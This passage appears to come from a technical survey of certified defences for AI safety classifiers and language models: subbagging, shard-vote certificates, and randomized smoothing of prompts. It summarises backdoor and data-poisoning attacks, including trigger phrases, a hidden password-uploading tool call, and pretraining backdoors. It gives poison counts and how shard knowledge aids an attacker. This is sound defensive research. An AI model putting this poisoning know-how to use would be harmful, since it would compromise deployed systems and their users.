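This kind of noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of ensemble members, so using five times as many reduces it by a factor of about 2.2. A case that is almost exactly tied can still flip.

Another remedy, which the study didn't try, may take less computation. After removing an example, a developer could keep every member trained without it. In each subsample that contained the example, the developer could replace it with one chosen at random from outside that subsample, then retrain that member with its old seed. The resulting subsamples would have exactly the same distribution as subsamples drawn from the reduced dataset. Half of the members would be unchanged, and the training data for the rest would differ by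 one example. For a stable base classifier, most of the noise should then cancel out of the comparison. This wouldn't help two teams that build their ensembles independently.

Subbagging can make a classifier more accurate but less stable. Subbagging a heavily simplified decision tree raised the share of correct labels from 41.4% to 49.9%, but it also raised the worst instability from 0.004 to 0.794.

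### A guaranteed level, not an improvement

These results are consistent with the theorem, which does not guarantee that subbagging improves stability. With 6,115 records, five labels and subsamples of half the data, the theorem limits the typical (root mean square) movement of the probabilities to about 0.011. The probabilities from naive Bayes alone moved by about a tenth of that, so subbagging could make it ten times less stable and still stay within the limit. The measured movement of 0.012 is slightly above the limit, which is possible because the limit applies to an average over all subsamples.

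The averages in the table fit this reading. The nine classifiers started between 0.000 and 0.159, and after subbagging they all ended between 0.003 and 0.019. This was a large improvement for two and a small loss for seven. Barber and Samworth note that a limit like this can be loose for any particular procedure even though no smaller limit holds for all procedures.

Adding the inflated argmax brought average instability to 0.000, to three decimal places, for all nine. For this data set and ε = 0.05, the theorem's bound on worst-case instability is about 0.052 for an ensemble of unlimited size, and three of the six figures in the last column are above that. Part of the excess may come from the study's use of the stricter overlap definition, and much of the rest probably comes from the limited number of ensemble members. For the same three classifiers, worst-case instability also remained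 higher than that of the original classifier.

A classifier's stability depends on its data and settings as well as its type. Logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, was among the stable classifiers in this study, which strongly restricted how closely the model could fit the data. But in a simulation by Soloff and colleagues with 500 examples and 200 features, removing one example often shifted logistic regression's predictions considerably. Subbagging made these shifts much smaller.

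### Larger changes to the training data

Subbagging can reduce instability when more of the data changes, even if it increases instability when one record is removed. In the cause-of-death study, subbagging raised the decision tree's average instability from 0.002 to 0.013 after a single removal. The study also drew bootstrap resamples, as in Breiman's original bagging, which each omitted about 37% of the records. Across these resamples, subbagging reduced the tree's average instability from 0.317 to 0.125.

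A developer who expects to replace much of the training data over time should probably accept that trade, but a team that only deletes the occasional mislabelled request might not. The benefit also depends on the classifier, since for a linear classifier and for naive Bayes, stability became about the same with and without subbagging as the changes grew.

The study's explanation builds on work by Yves Grandvalet, who argued that bagging evens out the influence of individual training examples. Half of the ensemble's members train without any given record, which limits the effect of a single unusual one. But nearly every member trains on at least one record from a cluster of ten similar ones, so subbagging does much less to reduce the cluster's joint influence. This is a concern for safety classifiers because someone who plants misleading examples can easily plant ten similar ones.

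Subsample size affected stability less than the theory might suggest. The neural network was about as stable when each member trained on 95% of the records as when each trained on 50%, although the theorem allows 19 times as many influential examples at 95%. A team could use larger subsamples to protect accuracy and still get most of the practical benefit, but it would be relying on the experiment rather than the guarantee.

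### Ensembles of nearly equally good models

Subbagging makes its members differ by withholding some of the data from each. The study also tested ensembles whose members all fit the full data almost as well as the best model does. Such models form the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest.

Listing such a set is practical for only a few kinds of model, so the study used small decision trees. It collected about 5,000 of the best trees, discarded those with duplicate predictions, grouped similar ones and combined the groups' predictions by voting.

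On home-equity credit records, with 1,000 of the 7,844 training records removed at a time, the vote reduced average instability from 0.041 to 0.005, as did subbagging. On an artificial data set designed to favour the new method, the vote reduced average instability from 0.275 to 0.080, while subbagging reduced it to 0.033. The vote's worst case was lower than subbagging's, at 0.69 against 0.86. On criminal reoffending records, the vote had a lower average than subbagging (0.052 against 0.067) but a higher worst case than a single tree.

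The method fails when the trees are too much alike. The credit data produced 5,497 trees but only 347 distinct sets of predictions. For example, if two features carry the same information, one tree can use the first and another the second, but both make the same predictions, so a vote between them achieves nothing. Disagreement alone isn't sufficient, though, since the study found no consistent link between how much the trees disagreed and how much stability the vote added.

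It can also make a stable classifier less stable, for a different reason than subbagging does. Removing a record slightly changes the error of every tree, so trees near the margin enter or leave the set. If the original classifier rarely flips, this turnover becomes the main source of flips. Averaging repeated runs would not help, because the procedure involves no random draws.

For a safety team, the larger drawback is that no theorem guarantees the method's stability. It selects its trees using all the data, so no tree is independent of a given record and the argument for subbagging doesn't apply. Fine-tuning a language model with many seeds and keeping the best few runs would have the same weakness.

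### Whether a test could replace the guarantee

If subbagging harms stable classifiers, the obvious plan is to test each classifier first and subbag it only if it fails the test. Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, examined what such a test could achieve. Their tester can't analyse the training procedure but can run it any number of times on real, resampled or invented data, choosing each new data set based on earlier results. The tester then either declares the procedure stable or declines to.

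Here a procedure counts as stable if, for random training data and a random test input, removing one example shifts the score by more than ε with probability at most δ. This is weaker than the property subbagging guarantees, which holds for every data set. For any unstable procedure and any source of data, the test must have at most an α chance of wrongly declaring the procedure stable.

A simple test meets this requirement. The tester splits the labelled data into groups of *n* examples, trains on each group with and without one example, and compares the two scores on a fresh input. The tester declares the procedure stable if the scores differ by more than ε in few enough groups. With κ groups, a perfectly stable procedure passes with probability α/(1 − δ)^κ, or with certainty if that expression exceeds 1.

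The running example uses ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and α = 0.05. If the ensemble is large enough, subbagging with each member trained on half of the 10,000 requests guarantees stability at this ε and δ without any test.

| Labelled requests available | Chance that a perfectly stable procedure passes |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.05% |
| 100,000 | 5.5% |
| 1 million | 13.7% |
| 3 million | 100% |

With 10,000 requests, the test is practically useless. It declares a perfectly stable procedure stable 5.05% of the time, barely more often than a tester who ignored the data and declared stability at random 5% of the time.

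Kim and Barber prove that cleverer tests can't beat this simple one in such cases, provided that the inputs and labels can take a continuous range of values. Their proof alters a stable procedure so that its scores go badly wrong whenever one particular example, the trigger, is in the training data. It also alters the source of the data so that slightly more than 1% of data sets of size *n* contain the trigger. The altered procedure is now unstable, but in almost 99% of cases a tester with *n* examples sees exactly what they would have seen before. The tester may pass the altered procedure at most 5% of the time, so they can pass the original at most about 5.05% of the time (5%/0.99). Retraining on resampled data doesn't help, because the trigger isn't in the sample.

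Inspecting the trained models barely helps either. The limit stays essentially the same even if the tester can read every model completely and knows that all of them are linear, because the training procedure may still react to an example that nobody has tried.

The assumption of continuous values doesn't fit a safety classifier, which takes text as input and outputs one of two labels. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extended the result to finite sets of inputs and labels and to testers with limited computing power. They found that when data are scarce, a tester can certify stability only if the possible inputs and labels are few enough to try essentially all of them. Two labels are easy to try, but ten-word requests from a vocabulary of 10,000 words already have 10⁴⁰ possible forms.

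Luo and Barber's limit is somewhat less restrictive for companies with a lot of traffic. With two labels, unlabelled requests count towards the amount of data needed, so the limit doesn't exclude a test that uses 10,000 labelled requests and several million unlabelled ones. However, they don't provide a test that achieves this. Computing power also limits testing. In the running example, any test that always passes a perfectly stable procedure needs the equivalent of about 300 training runs on 10,000 requests. The same computing power could train about 600 ensemble members, each on half of the data.

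Retraining experiments are still useful for checking one data set and one request. A developer can remove randomly chosen examples, retrain, and estimate what share of examples would flip the answer if removed. That estimate needs no assumptions about the data or the model, because the developer draws the removals at random from a known list. But it applies only to that data set and that request. It gives no protection against a trigger added before the next round of training, whereas subbagging continues to limit how many examples can have a large effect.

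Both papers suggest easier questions that a test might answer. Kim and Barber propose fixing the observed data and asking only how the model would react to one new random example. They leave open whether a tester could establish this more reliably. Luo and Barber suggest using some knowledge of how the algorithm works, for instance when a complicated model turns each input into a list of numbers and a simple, well-understood method makes the final prediction. A linear probe on a language model's internal activity has roughly this form. If the language model stays fixed and the developer trains the probe with a suitable penalty, the older theory of Bousquet and Elisseeff can bound how much each labelled request affects the probe, without a test or an ensemble.

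## Certificates against altered fine-tuning data in language models

The older theory gives no such bound when a developer fine-tunes a whole language model instead of a probe. The developer can still train each ensemble member on its own shard of the data and count the votes to prove that a particular answer would stay the same despite limited changes to the training data. This proof, called a certificate, covers one request at a time, but it holds against every change up to a stated size, including changes an attacker chooses.

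*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced shard-vote certificates for image classifiers. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) certifies a single model by bounding the parameter values that training could reach if an attacker altered the data, but its experiments cover tasks such as medical imaging and driving, not language.

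### Counting votes

With one member per shard, adding or removing a training example switches at most one vote, which shrinks the lead by at most two. A lead of at least 2*k* + 1 votes therefore survives *k* such changes.

In the earlier example with 20 shards, the vote was 18 to 2 for refusing the weapon request, a lead of 16. That is at least 2 × 7 + 1, so the refusal holds after any seven changes. An eighth could produce a tie, and the system would then comply.

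The proof requires the other members to stay exactly the same. Levine and Feizi therefore compute each example's shard from its own content. If the developer instead cut a list into 20 pieces, one example inserted at the top would push another example across every boundary and change all 20 shards. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples within each shard and fix the training seed. Rewriting an example can still affect two shards, because the new version may belong in a different one, so they count a rewrite as two changes. For the weapon request, the certificate covers seven planted examples but only three rewritten ones.

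The guarantee also covers data that already contain planted examples. If up to seven of the 10,000 requests were planted, the same count proves that removing them would not change the decision.

The number of training-data changes that a majority vote can withstand is at most about half the number of shards. More shards raise this limit but leave each member with less data, which can make both accuracy and the guarantee worse. Levine and Feizi tested different numbers of shards on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs. With 50 shards, the ensemble was right on 70.2% of test images, and for half of all test images its answer was both right and guaranteed to withstand nine changes. With 250 shards, single members were right only 35.2% of the time, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 55.7%, and its answers for half of all test images were right and guaranteed to withstand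 only five changes.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes 500 clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than some fixed multiple of 10,000/500 = 20 poisoned examples in a data set of 10,000. If this is true, shard voting would be optimal up to a constant factor, provided that its members learn from as few examples as possible.

Members can learn from very few examples if they share most of their learned features. In a second version of the method, Levine and Feizi assumed that an attacker could change only the labels, so all members could use features learned from the full set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, the ensemble was 89.0% accurate, and its predictions for half of the test images were certified against 392 changed labels. Fine-tuning a language model on shards resembles this version, because every member starts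 from the same pretrained model, which the developer has to trust.

### Refusing on fewer votes

A safety team may worry more about an attacker who forces compliance than about one who forces refusals. It can strengthen the guarantee against forced compliance by lowering the number of votes needed to refuse. If a request has *v* votes for refusal and the system refuses at *t* or more, an attacker must change *v* − *t* + 1 votes to force compliance. For the weapon request, which has 18 votes for refusal, the attacker must change 8 votes under majority rule (*t* = 11) and 16 if three votes are enough to refuse (*t* = 3).

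The table also shows how this affects a harmless request that one member votes to refuse. The last column assumes that each member wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, independently of the others.

| Votes needed to refuse | Changed votes that force compliance on the weapon request | Changed votes that force refusal of the harmless request | Harmless requests refused without any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
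| 11 | 8 | 10 | under 0.01% |
| 6 | 13 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 7.5% |

On these numbers, six votes looks like a much better choice than three, since it gives most of the extra protection with almost no false refusals. But members that share a pretrained model tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 wrongly refused the same 5% of harmless requests, the false refusal rate would be 5% under every rule. The team would have to measure how much the members' mistakes overlap on its own data before choosing a threshold.

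A lower threshold also makes sabotage easier. Under the three-vote rule, someone who wants the system to refuse a competitor's harmless product questions may need to plant only two or three examples.

### From one label to a whole reply

A guard model can give its verdict in one token, but a chatbot's refusals and answers take many tokens. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends shard votes to generated text.

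Text is harder to certify than a single label because a model chooses each token based on the ones before it. A certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same, so it guarantees nothing if an attacker can change one of them. Voting on whole replies is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible 100-token replies, and two ensemble members will seldom write the same one.

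Ghitu and Wicker therefore let the members vote on one token at a time, and all of them continue from the winning token. The certificate for the first *L* tokens is the smallest of the *L* separate certificates. An attacker with too few changes to break any of them can't alter the first token, so every member votes on the second token after reading the same text as it would without the attack. The same reasoning applies to each later token up to the *L*th.

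This guarantees that no token changes, which Ghitu and Wicker call stability. That is often stricter than necessary for a reply in ordinary language. If a user asks how to clean a kitchen counter, it doesn't matter whether the reply begins with "You" or "To", but it matters a great deal whether it recommends mixing bleach with water or with ammonia. Ghitu and Wicker therefore define a second property, validity, which means that an attacker cannot induce a particular harmful output that the developer has named in advance.

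The two can differ widely. Suppose 20 members vote on the first token of the reply to the weapon request, with 10 votes for "I", 9 for "Sorry", 1 for "As" and none for "Sure". Changing one vote can put "Sorry" ahead of "I", which breaks stability, though both words probably begin a refusal. To make "Sure" win, an attacker has to take votes from both leading words. This requires at least seven changes. Moving four votes from "I" and three from "Sorry" gives "Sure" 7 votes and leaves the other two with 6 each. Six changes are not enough, so this reply is valid against six.

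Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, does this calculation for any vote. Step by step, it takes votes from the leading tokens and gives them to the harmful token, which is the best an attacker can do.

The formula printed in the paper, however, is right only if the harmful token starts with no votes. It gives the token's final vote count rather than the number of votes that had to change. If a safe token has 300 votes and the harmful one has 200, the formula returns 250, although changing 51 votes is enough. Subtracting the harmful token's initial votes fixes this. If Ghitu and Wicker's code contains the same error, some of their validity results are too high.

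To rule out a harmful sentence, the developer gives the ensemble the prompt and the sentence's first few tokens, then checks whether an attacker could induce the next token. This works only for sentences listed in advance, and a paraphrase would serve an attacker just as well. Validity is therefore most useful where the harmful outputs form a short list, as they do when a model chooses between tools.

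### Five hundred members choosing a tool

An AI agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things like send an email or transfer money. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples involving 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo 2 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, on each shard. They counted every valid call other than the one the ensemble chose as harmful.

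The median radius was 249, which here means that for half of the test cases an attacker would have to make at least 249 changes, about 0.5% of the data. The highest possible value was 250, so nearly all of the 500 members must have agreed in a typical case. (A cheaper form of fine-tuning lowered both the radius and the accuracy.)

With shards of only 100 examples, the ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning. It still picked the wrong tool in a third of cases, and a certificate applies equally to wrong and right choices. Each shard had fewer examples than there were tools, so much of the members' agreement probably comes from the model they all started with.

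### Twenty members trained on preferences

The second experiment is closer to refusals. Companies often train chatbots on pairs of replies in which people have marked the better one. Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's public data set of such preferences into 20 shards and trained 20 versions of each of three small models. The table shows the share of test prompts for which no attacker making *k* changes to the preference data could change the reply's first token.

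| Model | Plain vote, *k* = 1 | Plain vote, *k* = 5 | Plain vote, *k* = 9 | Run-off, *k* = 1 | Run-off, *k* = 5 | Run-off, *k* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% |

The first token matters because many attacks on chatbots work by turning an opening like "Sorry" into "Sure". Surviving nine changes under plain voting requires a lead of 19 votes, so all 20 members must agree. Given this strict requirement, 45.5% for OLMo is fairly high.

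The run-off columns use a voting rule from *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023). A plain vote wastes the votes of members that choose neither of the two leading answers. Suppose 9 members vote for "I" as the first token, 5 for "Sorry" and 6 for various others. The lead of 4 survives only one change. In a second round, every member votes for whichever of "I" and "Sorry" it scores higher. If five of the six remaining members score "I" higher, "I" wins 14 to 6, a lead of 8. An attacker can also try to change which two answers reach the second round, so the certificate is the smaller of the limits for the two rounds. In this example it could rise from one change to as many as three.

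Rezaei and colleagues found gains of up to about 5 percentage points on image tests. The gains in the table are much larger, presumably because votes are spread more widely across tokens than across ten image labels. The run-off changes nothing for a classifier that only answers "harmful" or "harmless", since both labels always reach the second round.

Longer stretches of text were hard to protect. Under plain voting, the part of the reply in which no token could change averaged about 6 tokens at *k* = 1 and less than one at *k* = 9. The run-off raised these averages to about 8 tokens and about one, respectively.

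When the ensemble members voted on five-token phrases, later phrases were more stable than earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker found that the members tended to fall back on a standard refusal, especially when each had less data. This helps certify refusals, but it suggests that some of the measured stability comes from members that have learned to do little except refuse.

The validity results look better. Ghitu and Wicker used as the harmful output the reply in each pair that people had marked as helpful but that might be unsafe. At *k* = 5, no attacker could induce that reply's first token for 96% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model. At *k* = 9, the share fell to between 26% and 55%. They report 93% to 99% at *k* = 9 for an attacker who has to spoil many of 100 prompts with the same nine changes, but that guarantee does not protect any particular prompt, which matters if the attacker cares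 about only one.

### A real attack on the same ensembles

Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned about 10% of the preference data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase. The models were meant to bring up a chosen topic, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?". A single model trained on all the data mentioned the topic in up to 48.9% more replies than a clean model did. For the ensembles, the increase was at most 5.7%, and it was smaller than the single model's in all 24 comparisons.

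The certificates can't explain this, because when 10% of the data is poisoned, every shard contains far more poison than it takes to void them. A more likely reason is that each member trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. Each member also trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so the members may have learned less of everything. Testing one member alone against the attack would show how much of the protection comes from the vote.

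### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

A certificate for nine changes, or for 249, is of little use if attackers can easily plant more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attack needs. They trained from scratch 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger.

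The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

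The closeness of 250 to the tool-calling radius of 249 is a coincidence. Those 250 documents went into pretraining, which the certificates don't cover. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are a fairer comparison. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples brought the attack's success rate above 80% at every dataset size.

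Other attacks on fine-tuning need similar numbers of poisoned examples. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses prompt length as the trigger and reached an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned examples. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) mixed 25 to 100 harmful examples into sets of 5,000 and found that larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster. A certificate from 20 shards covers at most nine changes, well below all these figures.

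To guarantee that 90 planted examples cannot change a decision, the ensemble needs a lead of 181 votes. In the running example, this requires at least 181 members with about 55 labelled requests each, and with exactly 181 members, all would have to agree. This may be feasible, since shards of 100 examples were enough to train a useful tool-caller.

Sharding compares more favourably with training a single model as data sets grow. The number of poisoned examples needed to take over a single model hardly increases with the amount of clean data, whereas the number of shards can increase in proportion to it. At 100 examples per shard, 50,000 examples support 500 models and a million would support 10,000, enough for a unanimous vote to survive almost 5,000 changes. An attacker would then have to control a fixed percentage of the data, but the developer would have to run 10,000 models for this protection.

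Certificates are also pessimistic, because they are calculated as if one poisoned example were enough to control a member's vote. If it actually takes 50, an attacker who knows how the developer assigns examples to shards could try to overturn the 18-to-2 vote by targeting eight members with 400 examples. Without that knowledge, the attacker would need closer to 1,000, spread over all 20 shards.

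Some attacks need even more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make a hidden tool call that uploads the user's passwords once the date reaches a chosen year. In 161 training runs, the agents never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data. A single model would apparently have withstood 249 planted examples of this kind. But the 750 figure comes from one attack on one model, and a better attack could need fewer examples, whereas a certificate also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

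### What all members share

The certificates in these experiments cover only the fine-tuning data. Every ensemble member starts from the same pretrained model, so poisoning that model can affect all of them.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that later training on clean data may not remove a backdoor planted during pretraining. The researchers trained models from scratch on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then turned them into agents through three further stages of clean training. For 92.7% of requests containing a file path with the word "anthropic", the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued a command to download and run the attacker's script at least once in 32 attempts. With a rarer trigger the figure was 10.5%, and in a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents it was 1.4%.

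Souly and colleagues had found the opposite in a smaller test, where further training aimed at the unwanted behaviour almost eliminated a backdoor from pretraining. So the danger seems to depend on the attack and on the later training. Neither group tested an ensemble. A majority vote would probably stop a backdoor that fires in one attempt out of 32. But if the backdoor fires nearly every time, 20 members fine-tuned on 20 clean shards would all issue the command, and the vote would receive the highest possible certificate.

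A certificate applies to the exact prompt that the system receives, including any trigger in it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that shard votes therefore also protect against backdoors, as long as the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. If an ensemble trained on clean data would refuse the weapon request by 18 votes to 2 even with the trigger attached, then seven or fewer planted examples can't make the trigger work, even if the developer doesn't know what the trigger is.

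An attacker whose crafted prompt works on clean models does not need to poison the data. If the prompt gets all 20 members to comply with the weapon request, the vote is 20 to 0, and the certificate proves that nine changes to the training data could not have led to a refusal.

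## Certificates from averaging over altered copies of a prompt

An ensemble has to vary the prompt itself to limit the effect of a crafted prompt. Randomized smoothing does this by running one classifier on many randomly altered copies of a request and taking the majority decision.

### The original version, for images

The method grew out of differential privacy. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. If a classifier adds enough random noise while it processes an image, altering a few pixels can change the probability of any output by only a limited factor. The system averages each label's score over many noisy runs and picks the highest, so it avoids the occasional compliant answer that a randomised refusal would give. With two labels and δ = 0, a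 permitted change to the pixels can't flip the decision if the winning label's average score is above exp(2η)/(1 + exp(2η)), which is 0.73 for η = 0.5 and 0.88 for η = 1.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact limit for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ. Let *p*_A be the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. With two labels, no change to the image smaller than

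*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*_A)

can flip the decision. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. For σ = 0.5 and *p*_A = 0.99, the certified radius is about 1.16. A change of size 1 could alter 100 pixels by 25 steps each on a scale of 255.

The theorem holds for any classifier. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier, because one with a straight boundary between the labels can change its answer just beyond *R*. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their system was right on 67% of unaltered test images. Its answers were both correct and certified for 49% of test images at radius 0.5 and for 12% at radius 3.

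### Hiding words instead of adding noise

A word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, so systems for text hide words instead of altering them slightly. Suppose the system replaces each word of a prompt with a blank independently with probability ρ, and an attacker has changed *r* of the words. To compare the original prompt with the attacker's version, imagine using the same random blanks for both. In a share ρʳ of the copies, the blanks cover all *r* changed words, which makes those copies identical for the two prompts, so the classifier gives them the same label. Only the remaining copies can get different labels, so the share of votes for refusal changes by at most 1 − ρʳ.

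The same argument gave the worst-case limit for subbagging when an attacker removes several training examples. A visible word corresponds to a training example in a member's subsample, and the probability of inclusion is 1 − ρ.

For ρ = 0.9 and *r* = 3, the limit is 1 − 0.729 = 0.271. If the classifier chooses refusal on more than 77.1% of the copies, the majority decision will still be refusal whichever three words the attacker changes. However, the classifier sees only about a tenth of the words in each copy.

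| Chance of hiding a word | Words visible in a 50-word prompt, on average | Share needed to certify one changed word | Share needed to certify three changed words | Most changed words any vote can certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25 | impossible | impossible | 0 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 70% | 98.8% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 60% | 77.1% | 6 |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 55% | 64.3% | 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 51% | 53.0% | 68 |

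No vote can exceed 100%, so a certificate for *r* changed words requires ρʳ to be above one half, which gives the last column. A system that hides half of the words therefore can't certify even one changed word.

Short requests are a serious problem for this method. If only one word of a request reveals that it is harmful, 90% of the copies lack that word at ρ = 0.9, and the majority vote will probably classify the request as harmless. A certificate would also be undesirable for such requests, because a system whose refusal of "How do I build a bomb?" is certified against one changed word must also refuse "How do I build a shed?" The certificates suit long texts better, where the evidence is spread over many words and changing a few of them doesn't change the right answer.

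The system may receive a prompt that someone has already altered. If it complies and the vote certifies three words, it would also comply with every prompt that differs from this one in at most three words. The original prompt therefore can't be one that the system would have refused, unless someone changed more than three words.

Blanks keep every word in its place, so this argument covers replaced words but not added ones. The certificate can also cover additions if the system deletes the hidden words and closes the gaps. If an attacker adds *i* words, a share ρⁱ of the copies lose all of them and look like copies of the original prompt. So if a share *s* of the original's copies led to refusal, at least ρⁱ · *s* of the altered prompt's copies will too. At ρ = 0.9, refusal keeps its majority after three added words if *s* is above 68.6%.

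Twenty added words, about the length of a short adversarial suffix, would leave only 12% of the copies clean, which is far from a majority. A safety team could instead refuse whenever the classifier flags at least 10% of the copies as harmful. If it flagged every copy of the original request, the refusal would withstand any 20 added words. But the system would also refuse a harmless request if the classifier wrongly flagged a tenth of its copies, which seems likely to happen often when most of the words are missing.

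### How many copies the vote needs

A 50-word prompt has 2⁵⁰ possible patterns of blanks, so the system has to estimate the vote share from a sample. A sample can overstate the share, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound, which lies below the true share with a chosen probability, usually 95% or more.

Cohen and colleagues' method returns a label only if the vote passes the same kind of significance test that selective ensembles use. If each copy's label were a coin toss, the chance that *n* copies all agree, on either label, would be 2 · (1/2)ⁿ, which is 6.25% for five copies and 3.1% for six. At the usual 5% level, the system must therefore abstain if it has fewer than six copies, even when they all agree.

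The lower bound for a unanimous vote comes from similar reasoning. If the true share is *s*, all *n* copies agree on that label with probability *s*ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the bound 0.05^(1/*n*). Because this bound considers only one label, it passes one half at five copies instead of six. At ρ = 0.9, certification requires six unanimous copies for one changed word, 12 for three words, and 94 for six.

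Votes that are not unanimous need larger samples. If 18 of 20 copies favour refusal, the bound is about 0.72, which certifies the refusal against two changed words at ρ = 0.9. If 900 of 1,000 favour it, the bound is about 0.88, which certifies it against four.

At the 5% level, up to 500 of 10,000 certificates could be wrong. Cohen and colleagues used a 0.1% level for most of their experiments, and they drew 100,000 copies of each image to estimate the share. At the 0.1% level, certifying three words requires 27 unanimous copies.

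The certificate also covers only the vote over all possible copies, whereas the deployed system draws a new sample each time. An attacker could use the permitted changes to push the share of all copies that favour refusal down to just above one half, where samples often give the wrong majority or force the system to abstain. Requiring a margin solves this. If at least 82.1% of the copies favour refusal at ρ = 0.9, at least 55% still will after any three words change, and a vote over 1,000 copies then goes the wrong way less than 1% of the time.

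### How many words the certificates cover in practice

The best share of words to delete depends on the length of the text, because a long text still makes sense when most of it is missing. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts. For film reviews, which average 231 words, it deletes 90% of the words in reviews of average length or shorter and keeps about 23 words of any longer review, so a 460-word review loses 95% of its words. A second version, AdaptDel+, tunes the number of words to keep for each range of lengths.

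Letting the rate vary makes the proof harder. The original and altered prompts can still produce the same shortened copy, but with different probabilities, because an attacker who adds words also changes the deletion rate. Huang and colleagues therefore work out the lowest vote share that any classifier consistent with the original vote could give the altered prompt. Their guarantee covers added, removed and replaced words, and still requires no assumption about the classifier.

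They tested it with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, which they trained on shortened texts. Each certificate used 4,000 copies and a 5% error level. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered texts and the mean certified radius in words, counting wrong answers as a radius of zero.

| Task | Accuracy without smoothing | Fixed 90% deletion | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of Yelp reviews (five labels) | 69.3% | 58.6%, radius 0.75 | 57.0%, radius 0.99 | 56.2%, radius 0.77 |
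| Positive or negative film reviews | 93.5% | 88.3%, radius 2.35 | 88.0%, radius 2.86 | 88.1%, radius 2.77 |
| Spam emails | 98.0% | 97.8%, radius 5.03 | 97.7%, radius 6.25 | 96.9%, radius 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2%, radius 4.94 | 97.9%, radius 5.65 | 95.1%, radius 10.69 |

With fixed 90% deletion, the mean radius for spam is close to the maximum of six words, so nearly all the votes must have been very one-sided. Only a higher deletion rate could raise it much further, and AdaptDel+ more than doubled it while losing about one percentage point of accuracy. The radius for emails is more than four times as large as for film reviews, although the two are almost equally long on average. Presumably almost any handful of words from a spam email is enough to identify it, whereas a film review may contain both praise for the actors and criticism of the plot.

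The trade-off also appears within a single task. When Huang and colleagues raised the minimum deletion rate for film reviews from 50% to 95%, the mean radius grew from 0.34 to 4.26 words and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.3%.

A certified radius of three words is small for a 231-word text, and an attacker can change more than three words. On 200 film reviews, an automatic attack that replaces important words with similar ones reduced AdaptDel's accuracy from 86.0% to 48.5%. Harmful requests to a chatbot are often a sentence or two long, so they probably resemble the hardest of these tasks more than the spam emails.

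### Larger radii from an estimated factor

The limit 1 − ρʳ is pessimistic because it allows for every copy that shows a changed word to switch from refusal to compliance under attack. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this by multiplying the limit by a factor β. β is the share of these copies that had the winning label before the attack, since only their votes can be lost to it.

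This is valid for any particular set of changed words, but the attacker chooses the set, and β is largest for the words that contribute most to the decision. Zeng and colleagues estimate β by random sampling. They report certificates against any five changed words for more than half of the texts in a news dataset, and against any two for more than half of the sentences in a film-review dataset.

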